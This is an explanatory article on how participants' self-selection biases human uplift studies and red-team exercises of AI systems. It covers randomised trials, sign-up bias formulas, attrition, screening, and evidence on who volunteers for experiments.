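# Self-selection bias in human uplift studies and red-teaming of AI systems

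## What these studies measure and where people select themselves

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In a red-team exercise, people try to make an AI system behave harmfully so that its developers can find and fix the failures. Participants in both have usually chosen to be there. Self-selection refers to their choices about whether to take part, which tasks to bring, whether to use the AI and whether to stay to the end. These choices bias a result when people who choose differently also gain different amounts from AI or look for different failures.

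*Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a simple example of an uplift study. The researchers recruited 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools and, within each school, randomly assigned them to work either with a ChatGPT Pro account or without any internet access. All the apprentices attempted three occupational tasks, one from the curriculum and two deliberately beyond it. Those with the AI scored 26 to 44 percentage points higher, roughly double the other group's scores.

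That gain is relative to working with no internet, which the researchers chose because apprentices sit their vocational examinations that way. The gain might well have been smaller if the comparison group had used a search engine. The control condition is what the comparison group works with, and an uplift figure means little without it. In safety testing, the usual control condition is basic internet access without AI, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. Despite the name, measured uplift can be zero or negative.

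A company about to release a chatbot might run a red-team exercise. It invites two hundred people to use the chatbot for an afternoon and pays a bonus for any conversation in which the chatbot explains how to make a poison. Engineers use the transcripts to retrain the model or add a filter, and managers use them to judge whether the chatbot is ready for release.

Uplift results inform the same sort of decisions. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, that laws in New York and California require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and that several developers have promised to act when an evaluation crosses a stated risk threshold. A trial showing that a model helps novices with dangerous biology can therefore delay a release or lead to stronger safeguards. Studies of programmers,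 lawyers or students inform more ordinary decisions about whether to buy the tool and who should get it.

### What random assignment does

Every participant has two possible results, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it. The AI's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which researchers can't observe because they see only one of the two results. The average effect is the mean of these differences over some group of people.

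When a study randomly assigns who gets the AI, the two groups differ in skill, motivation and experience with chatbots only by chance, so the difference between their mean results estimates the AI's average effect. Without random assignment, comparing people who use AI with people who don't mixes the effect of the AI with every other difference between them. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, treats voluntary adoption as a source of severe bias.

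A trial has internal validity when the comparison within its sample is fair, so that only the AI accounts for the difference. It has external validity when the result also holds for other people, tasks and settings, especially for the target population, the people whose behaviour the result is meant to describe. A trial can have internal validity without external validity.

### One trial from invitation to analysed data

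Suppose researchers want to know how many hours a week an AI coding assistant saves working programmers. They invite 1,000 people chosen at random from a professional register. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Researchers | 1,000 |
| Answering the invitation | Programmers | 300 |
| Eligibility check | Researchers | 240 |
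| Listing ten jobs from their own work | Programmers | 240 |
| Random assignment | Chance | 120 with AI, 120 without |
| Using AI during the trial | Programmers | 84 in the AI group, 12 in the control group |
| Finishing and handing in results | Programmers | 108 with AI, 96 without |

People first select themselves when they sign up. Suppose half of the thousand would save four hours a week with the assistant and the other half would save nothing, so the average saving is two hours. If 180 of the 240 who enter belong to the half that benefits, the trial's estimate will be around three hours, even if everyone then follows the rules perfectly. That estimate is correct for the 240 but an hour, or 50%, too high for the thousand, and the extra hour is sign-up bias. The coin toss can't remove this bias because it only assigns people who have already signed up.

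List (2026), in *Two Selection Problems, One Bias Term*, finds it odd that an economics journal would reject a paper in which participants chose their own treatment but will accept one in which they chose whether to enter the experiment, even though the two biases have the same mathematical form.

The programmers who enter then choose which tasks to submit, as developers have done in trials by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. If they finish their lists before random assignment, neither group can tailor its list to the tool it will have, and the comparison is fair for those tasks. The tasks may still be unrepresentative of programmers' usual work, which random assignment can't correct. If people choose tasks after they learn their group, the two groups may do different work, which undermines internal validity as well. Researchers can take the same precaution with outcome measures.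 In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors had to name their measures of learning, engagement and satisfaction before they learned which condition their course would be in.

Random assignment determines who has access to the AI, but participants still choose whether and how much to use it. *Access is Not Enough* reports on two trials of an AI literacy platform in elementary schools. Nearly half of the students who were supposed to use the platform on their own never did, despite session time set aside for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Participants in a control group may also use AI they weren't assigned. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that they can turn to commercial AI tools after hours, and that performance bonuses give them a reason to.

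How this affects the result depends on the analysis. Researchers can compare all 120 programmers in the AI group with all 120 in the control group, regardless of who actually used AI. This keeps the full protection of random assignment and estimates the effect of being offered the AI, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Comparing the people who used AI with the people who didn't loses that protection. If the keenest programmers use AI the most and also work the fastest, the AI users will come out ahead even if the assistant is useless. Researchers may reasonably want to know the effect among actual users, but estimating it requires further assumptions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting that effect separately and making the intention-to-treat comparison the primary one.

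Last, some participants drop out. In the imagined trial, 12 programmers leave the AI group and 24 leave the control group. If those 24 were the ones who struggled most without AI, the remaining control programmers are stronger than the group originally assigned, and the AI looks less useful than it is. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because people drop out after they are assigned and can do so at different rates in the two groups. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on the main reporting standard for medical trials, warns that participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to resemble the rest.

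Real trials show the pattern in milder form. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) includes an experiment in which 7.9% of the control group did not finish, compared with 11.6% of the people who received a specific warning about the AI. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.064), and a combined analysis that excluded the specific-warning group gave nearly the same result, so attrition probably caused little bias.

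Participants can skip individual tasks as well as drop out of a study. Brosch and colleagues found that AI access made apprentices more likely to submit a real answer, especially on the task where unaided performance was lowest. Scoring only the submitted answers would therefore compare most of the AI group with the abler or more persistent part of the control group. The study's main figures avoid this bias because they reflect whether apprentices attempted a task as well as how well they scored.

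Random assignment fully protects the comparison between groups against choices people make before it, and against their choices about using the AI as long as the researchers analyse people as assigned. It does not make the volunteers or their tasks typical, and it cannot undo attrition. Red-team exercises have less protection because they normally have no random assignment or control group. Red-teamers also decide whether to join, which harms to try for and when to give up. Paskov and colleagues note that red-teaming often lacks the structure needed for reliable causal estimates. Self-selection in red-teaming mainly affects which failures are recorded.

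### Screening is a different matter

In the imagined trial, the seven hundred programmers who ignored the email selected themselves out, and nobody recorded why. The fall from 300 programmers to 240 is not self-selection, because the researchers turned those sixty people away under a rule, and anyone who reads the rule can work out whom it excludes.

Published counts often separate screening from self-selection, at least for some stages of a study. Researchers recruited 1,555 people from an online panel for the persuasion experiment with the uneven dropout. Of these, 144 were screened out for failing attention and bot checks, 60 quit before random assignment, and 135 failed to complete the study after it, leaving 1,216. The count starts with people who had already accepted the offer, so it leaves out everyone who declined. Medical trials have had the same gap in reporting. *A review of reporting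 of participant recruitment and retention in RCTs*, which covered 133 trials in six leading journals, found that only about half reported how many people failed the entry criteria, and about half reported how many refused to take part. Reporting was far better from random assignment onwards.

Researchers' screening can shift an average effect as much as volunteers' self-selection can. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical drug that prevents death. Some patients would live without it, some would die even with it, and the drug saves the rest. With strict screening, researchers might enrol a sample in which 30% would live anyway, 5% would die anyway and 65% would be saved by the drug, which gives an average effect of 0.65. In a broader sample with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the same drug has an average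 effect of 0.20. Gelman and his co-authors see nothing wrong with strict screening in an early test, where the aim is to find out whether the drug works on anyone, but it is a mistake to assume that the 0.65 applies to all patients.

A screening rule set by researchers can still select people by a choice they made themselves. The 19-university trial admitted only instructors who had not yet systematically built AI into their course, which left out the early enthusiasts. That rule makes sense for studying what happens when a newcomer adopts AI, but it means the trial's 42 instructors do not represent instructors in general.

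### What practitioners report about recruitment

Published accounts of uplift studies tend to include little detail about method, so little of this appears in print. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues instead interviewed 16 experts who had conducted, or were conducting, at least one uplift study of a large language model. Of the 16 distinct studies covered, 15 were randomised trials comparing people with and without the AI, six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven were meant in some way to gauge worst-case misuse by an attacker.

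The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Most used convenience sampling, recruiting willing people through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which was not covered in the interviews, is an extreme case. It measured uplift in reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers, and all five participants were co-authors of the study. They acknowledge that their expectations could have influenced the results.

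The experts described two obstacles to recruiting the population of interest. In much safety work it can't be recruited at all, because would-be attackers do not answer advertisements. Students or professionals stand in for them, as novices have in laboratory trials in biology, but these proxies differ from real adversaries in motives, incentives and constraints. In other fields the right people are available but expensive. One expert who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Some teams hand-pick a small sample because its members are more likely to stay to the end, although this makes the group less representative.

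Paskov and colleagues classify recruitment as a familiar problem for which standard remedies are still largely adequate. That seems right for the lawyers, since a bigger budget would bring them in, but too optimistic for the attackers.

They rate differences in AI literacy, meaning skill at using AI systems, as harder to handle. The one interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. The results from the German apprentices partly support this. Gains were generally larger among those whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median, though self-ratings are a rough measure and literacy was not randomly assigned. If people who are good with AI are also more willing to join a study about AI, a convenience sample will overstate what the average person gains today.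 It might come closer to what the average person will gain in a few years, and one expert complained that studies often fail to separate those two questions. Suggested remedies include measuring AI literacy before assignment, balancing the groups on it, and giving everyone some introductory training.

The interview study has a self-selection problem of its own. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts, offering no payment, and 16 took part. They found many of the names by asking each interviewee to suggest one or two more, which tends to keep a sample within one circle of acquaintances. Those who agreed were mostly American, male and academic. Only one person from industry took part despite repeated attempts, which the researchers attributed to limits on what company staff may disclose. The median of 110 participants and the reliance on convenience recruitment therefore describe studies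 whose researchers were free and willing to talk. AI companies' internal trials, which are the most closely tied to release decisions, may be larger or smaller, and may recruit more or less carefully.

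## How voluntary sign-up biases an estimate of uplift

In the imagined trial of programmers, sign-up bias made the estimate an hour a week too high. The estimate would have been too low if the people who gained most had been the least willing to join. List gives a general formula for the bias.

Let β be one person's gain from the AI, the difference Y(1) − Y(0), and let E(β) be the average gain in the target population. P is 1 for a person who would sign up if invited and 0 for a person who wouldn't, so its average, E(P), is the participation rate. The trial estimates E(β | P = 1), the average gain among people whose P is 1. Multiplying everyone's gain by P keeps the entrants' gains and sets all the others to zero. Averaging the result over the whole population and dividing by the share who enter therefore gives the entrants' average:

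E(β | P = 1) = E(Pβ) / E(P)

The covariance between P and β is E(Pβ) − E(P)E(β). It is positive when people who gain more are likelier to enter, and negative when they are less likely to. Subtracting E(β) from both sides of the line above gives the sign-up bias:

E(β | P = 1) − E(β) = Cov(P, β) / E(P)

This holds whatever people's reasons for joining and however their gains vary.

If 200 of 1,000 people would gain 30 points on a test from using AI and the other 800 would gain 5, the true average gain is 10 points. If half of the high gainers and a tenth of the low gainers sign up, the trial has 100 high gainers and 80 low gainers, and their average gain is 3,400 / 180, or 18.9 points. If the two sign-up rates are reversed, the trial has 20 high gainers and 400 low gainers, and the average is 6.2.

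| High gainers who sign up | Low gainers who sign up | Participation rate | Cov(P, β) | Trial's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 18% | 1.6 | 18.9 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 42% | −1.6 | 6.2 |

The covariance is equally large in the top and bottom rows, but the bias is smaller in the bottom row because more people enter.

A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes another formula for the bias, which Olsen, Orr, Bell and Stuart derived for trials run at several sites. The bias is the product of three quantities: the standard deviation of the effects, the standard deviation of the chances of inclusion divided by their average, and the correlation between the effects and the chances of inclusion. In the top row of the table, these are 10, 0.89 and 1, which gives the same bias of 8.9 points. If any of the three is zero, there is no bias. This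 happens, for example, when everyone gains the same amount.

The formula also shows that a low response rate doesn't by itself bias the estimate. If only 5% of high gainers and 1% of low gainers signed up, the estimate would still be 18.9, because high gainers would still be five times as likely to sign up.

### The link with choosing one's own treatment

Suppose nobody randomises anything, and a researcher simply compares people who chose to use AI with people who chose not to. Let D be 1 for the users and 0 for the others, and let U be how far a person's result without AI would lie above or below the average. The difference between the two groups' mean results is then

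E(β) + Cov(D, β) / E(D) + [E(U | D = 1) − E(U | D = 0)]

The middle term is sorting on gains, meaning that people who use AI may be the ones who benefit more from it. The term in brackets is baseline selection, the difference between the results users and non-users would have had if neither group had AI. Random assignment removes both terms because chance then determines D. List observes that sign-up bias has the same form as the middle term, with P in place of D.

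Baseline selection appeared in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment in which participants could decline AI help. In sessions that offered an AI to bargain on their behalf, participants who declined it did well. *Choose Your Agent* warns against reading that as an effect of declining, because the strongest bargainers seem to have been the ones who preferred to bargain for themselves.

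*A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) illustrates sorting on gains at the sign-up stage with an experiment on working from home in a Chinese firm. The firm asked for volunteers, researchers randomised among the eligible ones, almost everyone complied, and productivity rose a lot. This result doesn't show what would happen if the firm had everyone work from home, because the volunteers differed from their colleagues in things the firm could see, such as commuting time, and plausibly in things it couldn't, such as how well they motivate themselves. Andrews and Oster argue that the size of the bias depends on how much people privately know about their own gains.

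### A model of who signs up

To say how large the bias might be, List needs a model of the decision to join. He borrows one from labour economics, the Roy model, in which people choose whichever option they expect to suit them best. A person signs up when

γE(β | I) + Z′δ − v ≥ 0

Here, I is what the person knows on receiving the invitation, E(β | I) is the gain they expect given that knowledge, and γ is the weight of that expected gain in their decision. Z stands for other influences, such as the fee, free time, trust in the researchers and distance from the laboratory, and δ stands for their weights. The last term, v, covers any remaining influences specific to the person.

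Call the whole left-hand side a person's propensity to join. Let ρ be the correlation between this propensity and the person's gain, σ the standard deviation of gains, and p the participation rate. If gains and propensities together follow a normal distribution, the bias is

E(β | P = 1) − E(β) = ρσλ(p), with λ(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / p

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on it with a share p of the population below. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It measures how far above average the joiners' propensity is, in standard deviations. When half of the people invited join, the joiners are on average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. When only the keenest 2% join, they are 2.42 above it. Multiplying by ρσ converts that extra keenness into extra gain.

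List sets ρ at 0.3, which he regards as modest sorting, and σ equal to the average gain, which he considers typical of field studies. The first three columns below show his calibration. The last two apply it to a true average gain of 10, once with his value of ρ and once with its sign reversed.

| Participation rate | λ(p) | Bias as a share of the true gain | Estimate if ρ = 0.3 | Estimate if ρ = −0.3 |
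|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 24% | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 38% | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 53% | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 62% | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 2% | 2.42 | 73% | 17.3 | 2.7 |

The percentages are only as accurate as the inputs, and List chose 0.3 as an illustration, not an estimate. The steady rise down the table also depends on the model, in which the fewer people join, the keener they are, and keenness always has the same correlation with gains. In the two-group example, by contrast, a tenfold fall in sign-ups changed nothing.

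Even the participation rate, p, can be hard to determine, as a recent safety trial shows. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an unreleased Amazon model helped non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 were in the final data. With List's values for ρ and σ, a participation rate of 2,000 in 7,000 implies a bias of about 36%, and a rate of 527 in 7,000 implies about 57%. The first rate is probably closer to what the formula needs. The researchers vetted every registrant against rules about coursework, so much of the drop from 2,000 to 527 came from screening, though some registrants may also have lost interest. Nobody vetted the roughly 5,000 people who never registered, and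 many of them may also have been ineligible. If so, the participation rate among eligible people was even higher.

### The bias can run in either direction

Volunteers make AI look better than it is only if ρ is positive. If ρ is negative, the estimate is too low, sometimes by a lot. For example, if gains were spread twice as widely as List assumes, ρ were −0.3 and one person in ten joined, a trial would show almost no effect from an AI that helps people considerably on average.

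*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most such studies will use college students who are already highly motivated and know something about AI. Knowing how to use AI probably increases how much a person gains from it, but being a capable student may reduce that gain, because on many tasks AI helps weaker performers most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) reviews the evidence and cites a study in which inexperienced online sales agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. In other studies it cites, AI narrowed the gap between better and worse writers, and between better and worse consultants. It finds that AI narrows gaps where it supplies expertise that weaker users lack, or where its output is reliably good. Where users must judge for themselves which advice to follow, AI has tended to widen gaps or do harm. On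 a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked alone.

Both forces can operate in the same experiment. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated participants but didn't close it, which is partly explained by the more educated using the tool somewhat more effectively. The same paper cites a university debating competition where the more able participants gained more.

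So a single pool of volunteers could produce an overestimate on one task and an underestimate on another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand which user characteristics affect uplift. Until they do, there is little basis for a blanket rule that discounts volunteer studies.

### When success rates matter more than gains

Voluntary sign-up can also distort estimates of absolute success rates. Suppose 20% of a population could complete a task without AI, and AI adds 10 percentage points for everyone. If the volunteers are unusually able and 40% of them could complete it unaided, 50% of them will succeed with AI in the trial. The trial's uplift estimate of 10 points will be correct, but its success rate with AI will be 20 points higher than the population's 30%.

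This is baseline selection at the sign-up stage, and in List's notation its size is E(U | P = 1). He puts it in a footnote because his subject is treatment effects, but it matters in safety testing, where developers use both treatment effects and absolute scores. Gupta and colleagues apply several criteria. One compares plans written with the model against plans written with a search engine, so the volunteers' general ability largely cancels out. Another is whether specialists rate at least 10% of the model-assisted plans as expert-level, and there the volunteers' ability doesn't cancel out. In the biological part of the study, 19% of the assisted plans reached that level, although the model gave no material uplift. If the people who registered were more able or diligent than the average eligible non-expert, that 19% is probably too high for the wider group. This difference would affect the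 comparison with search only if it changed how much the model helped them.

In practice, voluntary sign-up would often bias an estimate of uplift. When AI helps weak performers most, a sample of strong performers has higher success rates but smaller gains than the population. Readers who saw only the success rates would overestimate how dangerous the AI is in most people's hands, and those who saw only the uplift would underestimate how useful it is to most people.

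### Is sign-up bias as serious as self-chosen treatment?

List finds no reason in the shared formula to hold the two problems to different standards. His algebra is correct, but his conclusion also depends on other premises.

When people choose their own treatment, the main reason to distrust the comparison is usually baseline selection, which can make a useless tool look helpful. Sorting on gains is a lesser concern. Adding the sorting term to E(β) gives E(β | D = 1), the average gain among people who chose AI. A study with sorting but no baseline selection would therefore give a correct answer for AI users, just as a trial gives a correct answer for its volunteers. Random assignment removes the bias from baseline selection, even when everyone in the trial volunteered.

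Ahlin (2023), in *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, separates the two biases in the same way but ends up closer to List. He considers organisations, such as microfinance lenders, that must agree before researchers can test a risky new practice on their clients. Randomising within a willing organisation eliminates baseline selection, but sorting on gains remains as a problem of external validity, where economists scrutinise it less. Repeating the trial elsewhere doesn't help if every new site is also a willing one. Ahlin adds that the two biases in a non-randomised comparison can offset each other. If adopters gain 6 points more than average but would have scored 6 points below non-adopters without the treatment, a naive comparison gives the right population average, while a trial on those same adopters gives an estimate 6 points too high. A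 trial is therefore not always more accurate, but this is no reason to prefer the naive comparison, because researchers couldn't tell from the data that the errors had cancelled.

The argument also needs Cov(P, β) to be about as large as Cov(D, β), and the shared formula doesn't guarantee that. Joining a study and adopting a tool are different decisions. In Ahlin's model they coincide only when managers care little about the future, expect to learn little from the experiment, already know how the treatment would work for them, or face a cost of taking part that exactly equals the value of what the organisation would learn. An organisation that expects to learn a lot may join a trial of something it would never have adopted outright, while high costs keep out all but the most optimistic.

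Ahlin's lenders resemble a company deciding whether to test an AI assistant on its staff, but not a student paid to spend an afternoon in a study of a chatbot she can already use at home. The student gets little from the AI by joining, so her expected gain from it may barely affect her decision to join. Sorting could still occur, because people who are curious about AI are likely both to answer the advert and to know how to use the tool. But there is no reason to expect it to match the sorting among people who decide to use AI at work every day.

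A randomised trial of volunteers is much better evidence of whether an AI helps the people in the study than a comparison of users with non-users. But it may be no better for predicting whether the AI would help other people, and List's complaint is justified on this point.

### "The estimate is correct for our sample"

Researchers can reply that they only claimed to measure the effect among their participants, in which case there is no bias. List accepts that this effect is well defined for a real group of people. He objects to applying it to other people without saying so, which happens as soon as a manager or regulator relies on it.

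List also rejects a more sophisticated version of the reply, which is that economists should accept estimates that apply only to volunteers because they readily accept estimates that apply only to compliers (here, people who use AI if encouraged and don't otherwise). He answers that random encouragement determines who counts as a complier, so researchers know what process defined the group even though they can't name its members. They don't know this for volunteers. He wants sign-up to be reported much as attrition is. Researchers often can't prevent people from dropping out, but journals expect them to measure the losses and put bounds on how much the estimate could be affected. For sign-up, he asks for a table comparing entrants with the people invited and a check of how the result changes under different values of ρ, among other things.

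Ahlin concludes that an organisation that would have refused to take part in the experiment has good reason to doubt that the result applies to it. Similarly, if a study finds that volunteers saved three hours a week with AI assistants, a team of programmers who dislike these assistants has good reason to doubt that it would save as much.

Sometimes, though, the volunteers are the right people to study. If a company plans to offer an assistant to staff who ask for it, the average over all staff is irrelevant. List writes P* for participation in the real programme, and the bias becomes

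E(β | P = 1) − E(β | P* = 1)

which is zero when the same people would enter the study and the programme. For that to be likely, the two must resemble each other in what people know beforehand and what joining costs them. A pilot that invites staff to request the assistant on the terms the company will later use comes close. A one-off study for a gift card might attract people who would never ask for the tool, and miss busy staff who would. If the company later makes the assistant compulsory, the relevant average changes and the old estimate no longer answers the question, however well it was matched before.

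### What the invitation reveals

People can sort on their gains only if they have some idea what those gains will be. In a clinical trial, patients must learn about the treatment and its likely benefits before they consent, so those who expect to benefit have good reason to enrol. Economics laboratories traditionally advertise something like "a decision-making study, earn $20, one hour." Readers can't guess from this how much the treatment would help them, so the term γE(β | I) is nearly the same for everyone and produces no sorting. List calls this an accidental virtue. Uplift researchers could likewise weaken sorting by recruiting without mentioning AI.

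A vague advert doesn't remove the other influences on sign-up, which may also be related to how much participants gain. List's example is a job training programme whose volunteers have time to spare because they have little work. Training may work unusually well or badly for them. An uplift study on a weekday afternoon will also attract students and people between jobs, and AI may help them more or less than it helps full-time professionals. A vague advert also doesn't help when the study measures a trait that makes people volunteer, such as trust or willingness to take risks.

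Who signs up depends on how researchers ask as well as on what they reveal. Brandon (2019), in *Social Pressure and Self-Selection in Experimental Policy Evaluation*, recruited door to door in the suburbs of Chicago for a trial of free LED light bulbs. The day before the visit, each of 4,888 households got a flyer, and some flyers, chosen at random, had a box that residents could tick to decline the visit. The box reduced the share who answered the door by 13%, but those who did answer were about 50% more likely to join, and overall sign-up didn't fall. The bulbs cut evening electricity use by 15% among households recruited with the box, but saved nothing among the others. Brandon suggests that a recruiter on the doorstep pressures people with little use for the bulbs into joining, which weakens sorting on gains, the tendency for people who would benefit more to be more likely to sign up.

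His recruitment rates imply that at most about a hundred households joined, so the contrast between 15% and nothing is rough. Still, the two flyers produced similar participation rates but different effects, so readers could not have detected the difference from the participation rate alone. They would have needed to see the flyers, and papers seldom include recruitment materials. Brandon surveyed 113 experimental evaluations in five leading economics journals and found that 38% relied on self-selected volunteers. Of those, 93% included none of their recruitment documents.

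### Randomisation can change who joins

Random assignment can itself deter people from signing up. Heckman (2020), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, restates an argument he first made in 1992 about job training. Cautious people tend to avoid a randomised trial of a course because they may not get a place, which makes it harder to plan around than ordinary enrolment. Course providers also have to recruit extra applicants to fill a control group, and those applicants may be less suited to the training.

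When researchers tried to evaluate a large American training programme using random assignment, more than 90% of the training centres they approached refused. Many objected to random assignment on ethical grounds, and almost half feared that a control group would make recruitment targets harder to meet. To persuade some centres to take part, the researchers cut the chance of an applicant being turned away from one in two to as little as one in six. Heckman also cites a medical study in which 4% of parents refused to enter their children in a non-randomised phase, while 34% of a subsample of the same parents refused a randomised one, although the treatments were no more threatening. Sianesi reports in *Dealing with randomisation bias in a social experiment exploiting the randomisation itself* that selection caused by randomisation left out more than a quarter of the eligible population in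 a British employment experiment.

List treats this as related to sign-up bias but distinct from it, because the cause is the lottery and not the information in the invitation. Heckman shows that it doesn't bias the estimate of the average effect if everyone gains equally, or if differences in gains don't affect the decision to join. Neither condition is safe to assume for AI. The lottery can also bias a study whose volunteers would otherwise be the right population. A company might invite the staff who would request its assistant, then lose the most eager of them by explaining that half will have to work without it.

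## Who volunteers for experiments and user studies

The direction of sign-up bias depends on who volunteers, which is hard to establish because people who decline usually leave no data. Some researchers therefore choose a group that has already supplied data for another purpose, such as students who all took the same tests on arriving at college, and invite everyone in it to an experiment. Others compare people who join at once with people who join only after several requests, and extrapolate to those who never join.

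Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, describe a postal survey of 3,116 fruit growers. Growers who answered the first mailing owned 456 trees on average, compared with 382 for the second mailing and 340 for the third. Unusually, there were records for every grower, and these showed that the 59% who never replied owned an average of 290. An average based on the first mailing alone would have been 127 trees too high, and one based on all three mailings would have been 56 too high. Even without the records, researchers could have inferred the direction of the bias from the downward trend.

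### The volunteer subject in psychology

In the 1960s, Ralph Rosnow and Robert Rosenthal began studying how volunteers differ from the population and, as Rosnow (1993) recalls in *The volunteer problem revisited*, whether volunteers are more likely to go along with what they think the experimenter expects. Their 1997 book lists 17 traits that distinguish volunteers. The evidence is strongest for education, with 24 of 26 studies finding volunteers significantly better educated. Volunteers also tend to be more sociable, to come from a higher social class and to care more about approval. They tend to score higher on intelligence tests, except in unusual research such as hypnosis, but only about half of 37 studies found a significant difference.

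These counts show the direction of a difference but not its size, and Rosnow and Rosenthal call the method crude. The studies are also decades old, and none involved chatbots. Still, two further findings probably apply to AI studies.

People who are interested in a study's topic are more likely to volunteer for it, and so are people who expect the researchers to think well of them. Each finding is based on at least 20 studies, at least six in seven of which agreed. An advert for a study of how well people work with AI would therefore probably attract people who like AI and people who think they are good at using it.

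People who volunteer once are also more likely to volunteer again. Across ten studies, the median correlation between volunteering once and volunteering again was 0.52. It was 0.80 when the second request was for the same task and 0.42 when it was for a different one. A laboratory that keeps inviting people from its own list will tend to get the same kinds of people.

Differences like these can alter a treatment effect in either direction. If a treatment is meant to make people more sociable, it can't change volunteers much, because they are sociable already. If the treatment is propaganda, volunteers may overreact to it, because people who want approval are easier to persuade. Both examples are hypothetical, but Rosnow and Jerry Suls measured something similar in a persuasion experiment on college students, some of whom had volunteered for another study. Answering a questionnaire beforehand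 made the volunteers more responsive to the message and the others less responsive. An AI trial that asks volunteers to rate their own productivity before and after they get a chatbot could have the same problem. A trial that scores their finished work is less vulnerable, because wanting to please the researchers doesn't by itself make the work better.

### Economics experiments that observed everyone invited

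Economists have more recent evidence, some of it covering whole populations of potential participants. For *Opting-in* (2013), Slonim, Wang and colleagues collected survey and experimental data from a typical recruitment pool before inviting its members to a laboratory. Those who came had lower incomes, worked fewer hours, volunteered more often and showed more interest in experiments and economics than those who did not.

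Spare time seems to have a large effect on who volunteers. In *Self-Selection and Variations in the Laboratory Measurement of Other-Regarding Preferences* (2012), 91% of the trainee truckers approached took part, because they were living at a training centre and gave up very little by joining. The evidence on money is less clear. Rosnow and Rosenthal concluded that larger rewards attract more volunteers, but Zhong, Deck and Henderson found in *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments?* (2024) that moderate changes in the advertised payment made little difference.

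Volunteers may differ from other people in income and free time but still behave the same way in the laboratory. *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?* (Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim, 2010) tested this with a short experiment on first-year students during compulsory tutorials at the University of Melbourne. Of the 1,197 students present, 1,173 agreed to take part. Some chose among six gambles, which measured their attitude to risk. Others made decisions in both roles of a trust game, in which one player sends some of $20 to an anonymous partner, the researchers triple the amount, and the partner decides how much to return.

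The researchers separately invited all the students to future laboratory experiments. In class, 74% ticked a box to say they were interested. Three months later only 24% filled in a five-minute online registration form, and in the end 12% came to the laboratory.

In *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011) studied a much larger population of 16,666 students at the University of Zurich, of whom 1,783 had taken part in at least one economics experiment. Every term the university asks each student whether they want to donate up to 12 Swiss francs in total to two charitable funds, so the researchers had a measure of generosity for everyone.

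| Study | Measure | Participants | Comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleave and colleagues | Share of money returned | 22.8% | 25.9% (all students) | 0.19 |
| Cleave and colleagues | Amount sent | $6.13 | $8.13 (all students) | 0.02 |
| Cleave and colleagues | Gamble chosen, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 3.40 | 3.64 (all students) | 0.26 |
| Falk and colleagues | First donation | CHF 8.45 | CHF 8.39 (non-participants) | 0.67 |
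| Falk and colleagues | Average of all donations | CHF 8.84 | CHF 8.66 (non-participants) | 0.09 |

List sums up the two studies by saying that participants' social and risk preferences differed little from the population's. The Zurich data support this well. The sample is so large that a difference of one standard deviation in students' first donation is very unlikely to go with a difference of more than 0.6 percentage points in their participation rate, which was 10.7%. But the donation is a noisy measure of generosity, and the noise can hide a real difference. Among students who had also played a giving game in the laboratory, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.29.

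The Melbourne results are less conclusive. Each average for participants is based on 58 to 75 people, and the margin of error on the share returned is wide enough that participants could be almost 30% less generous than the population. Students who sent nothing in the trust game were also clearly more likely to come to the laboratory, at about twice the rate of students who sent the full $20. Cleave and colleagues treat the share returned as the better measure of social preferences, because the amount sent also depends on attitudes to risk and on what the sender expects to get back.

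Averages can also hide selection within subgroups. In Melbourne, the women who joined tended to be more willing to take risks than other women, and the men more cautious than other men. The two patterns roughly cancelled out in the overall average, but they made the difference between men and women smaller in the laboratory than in the population. An uplift study could likewise misjudge the difference between groups even if its overall average is right.

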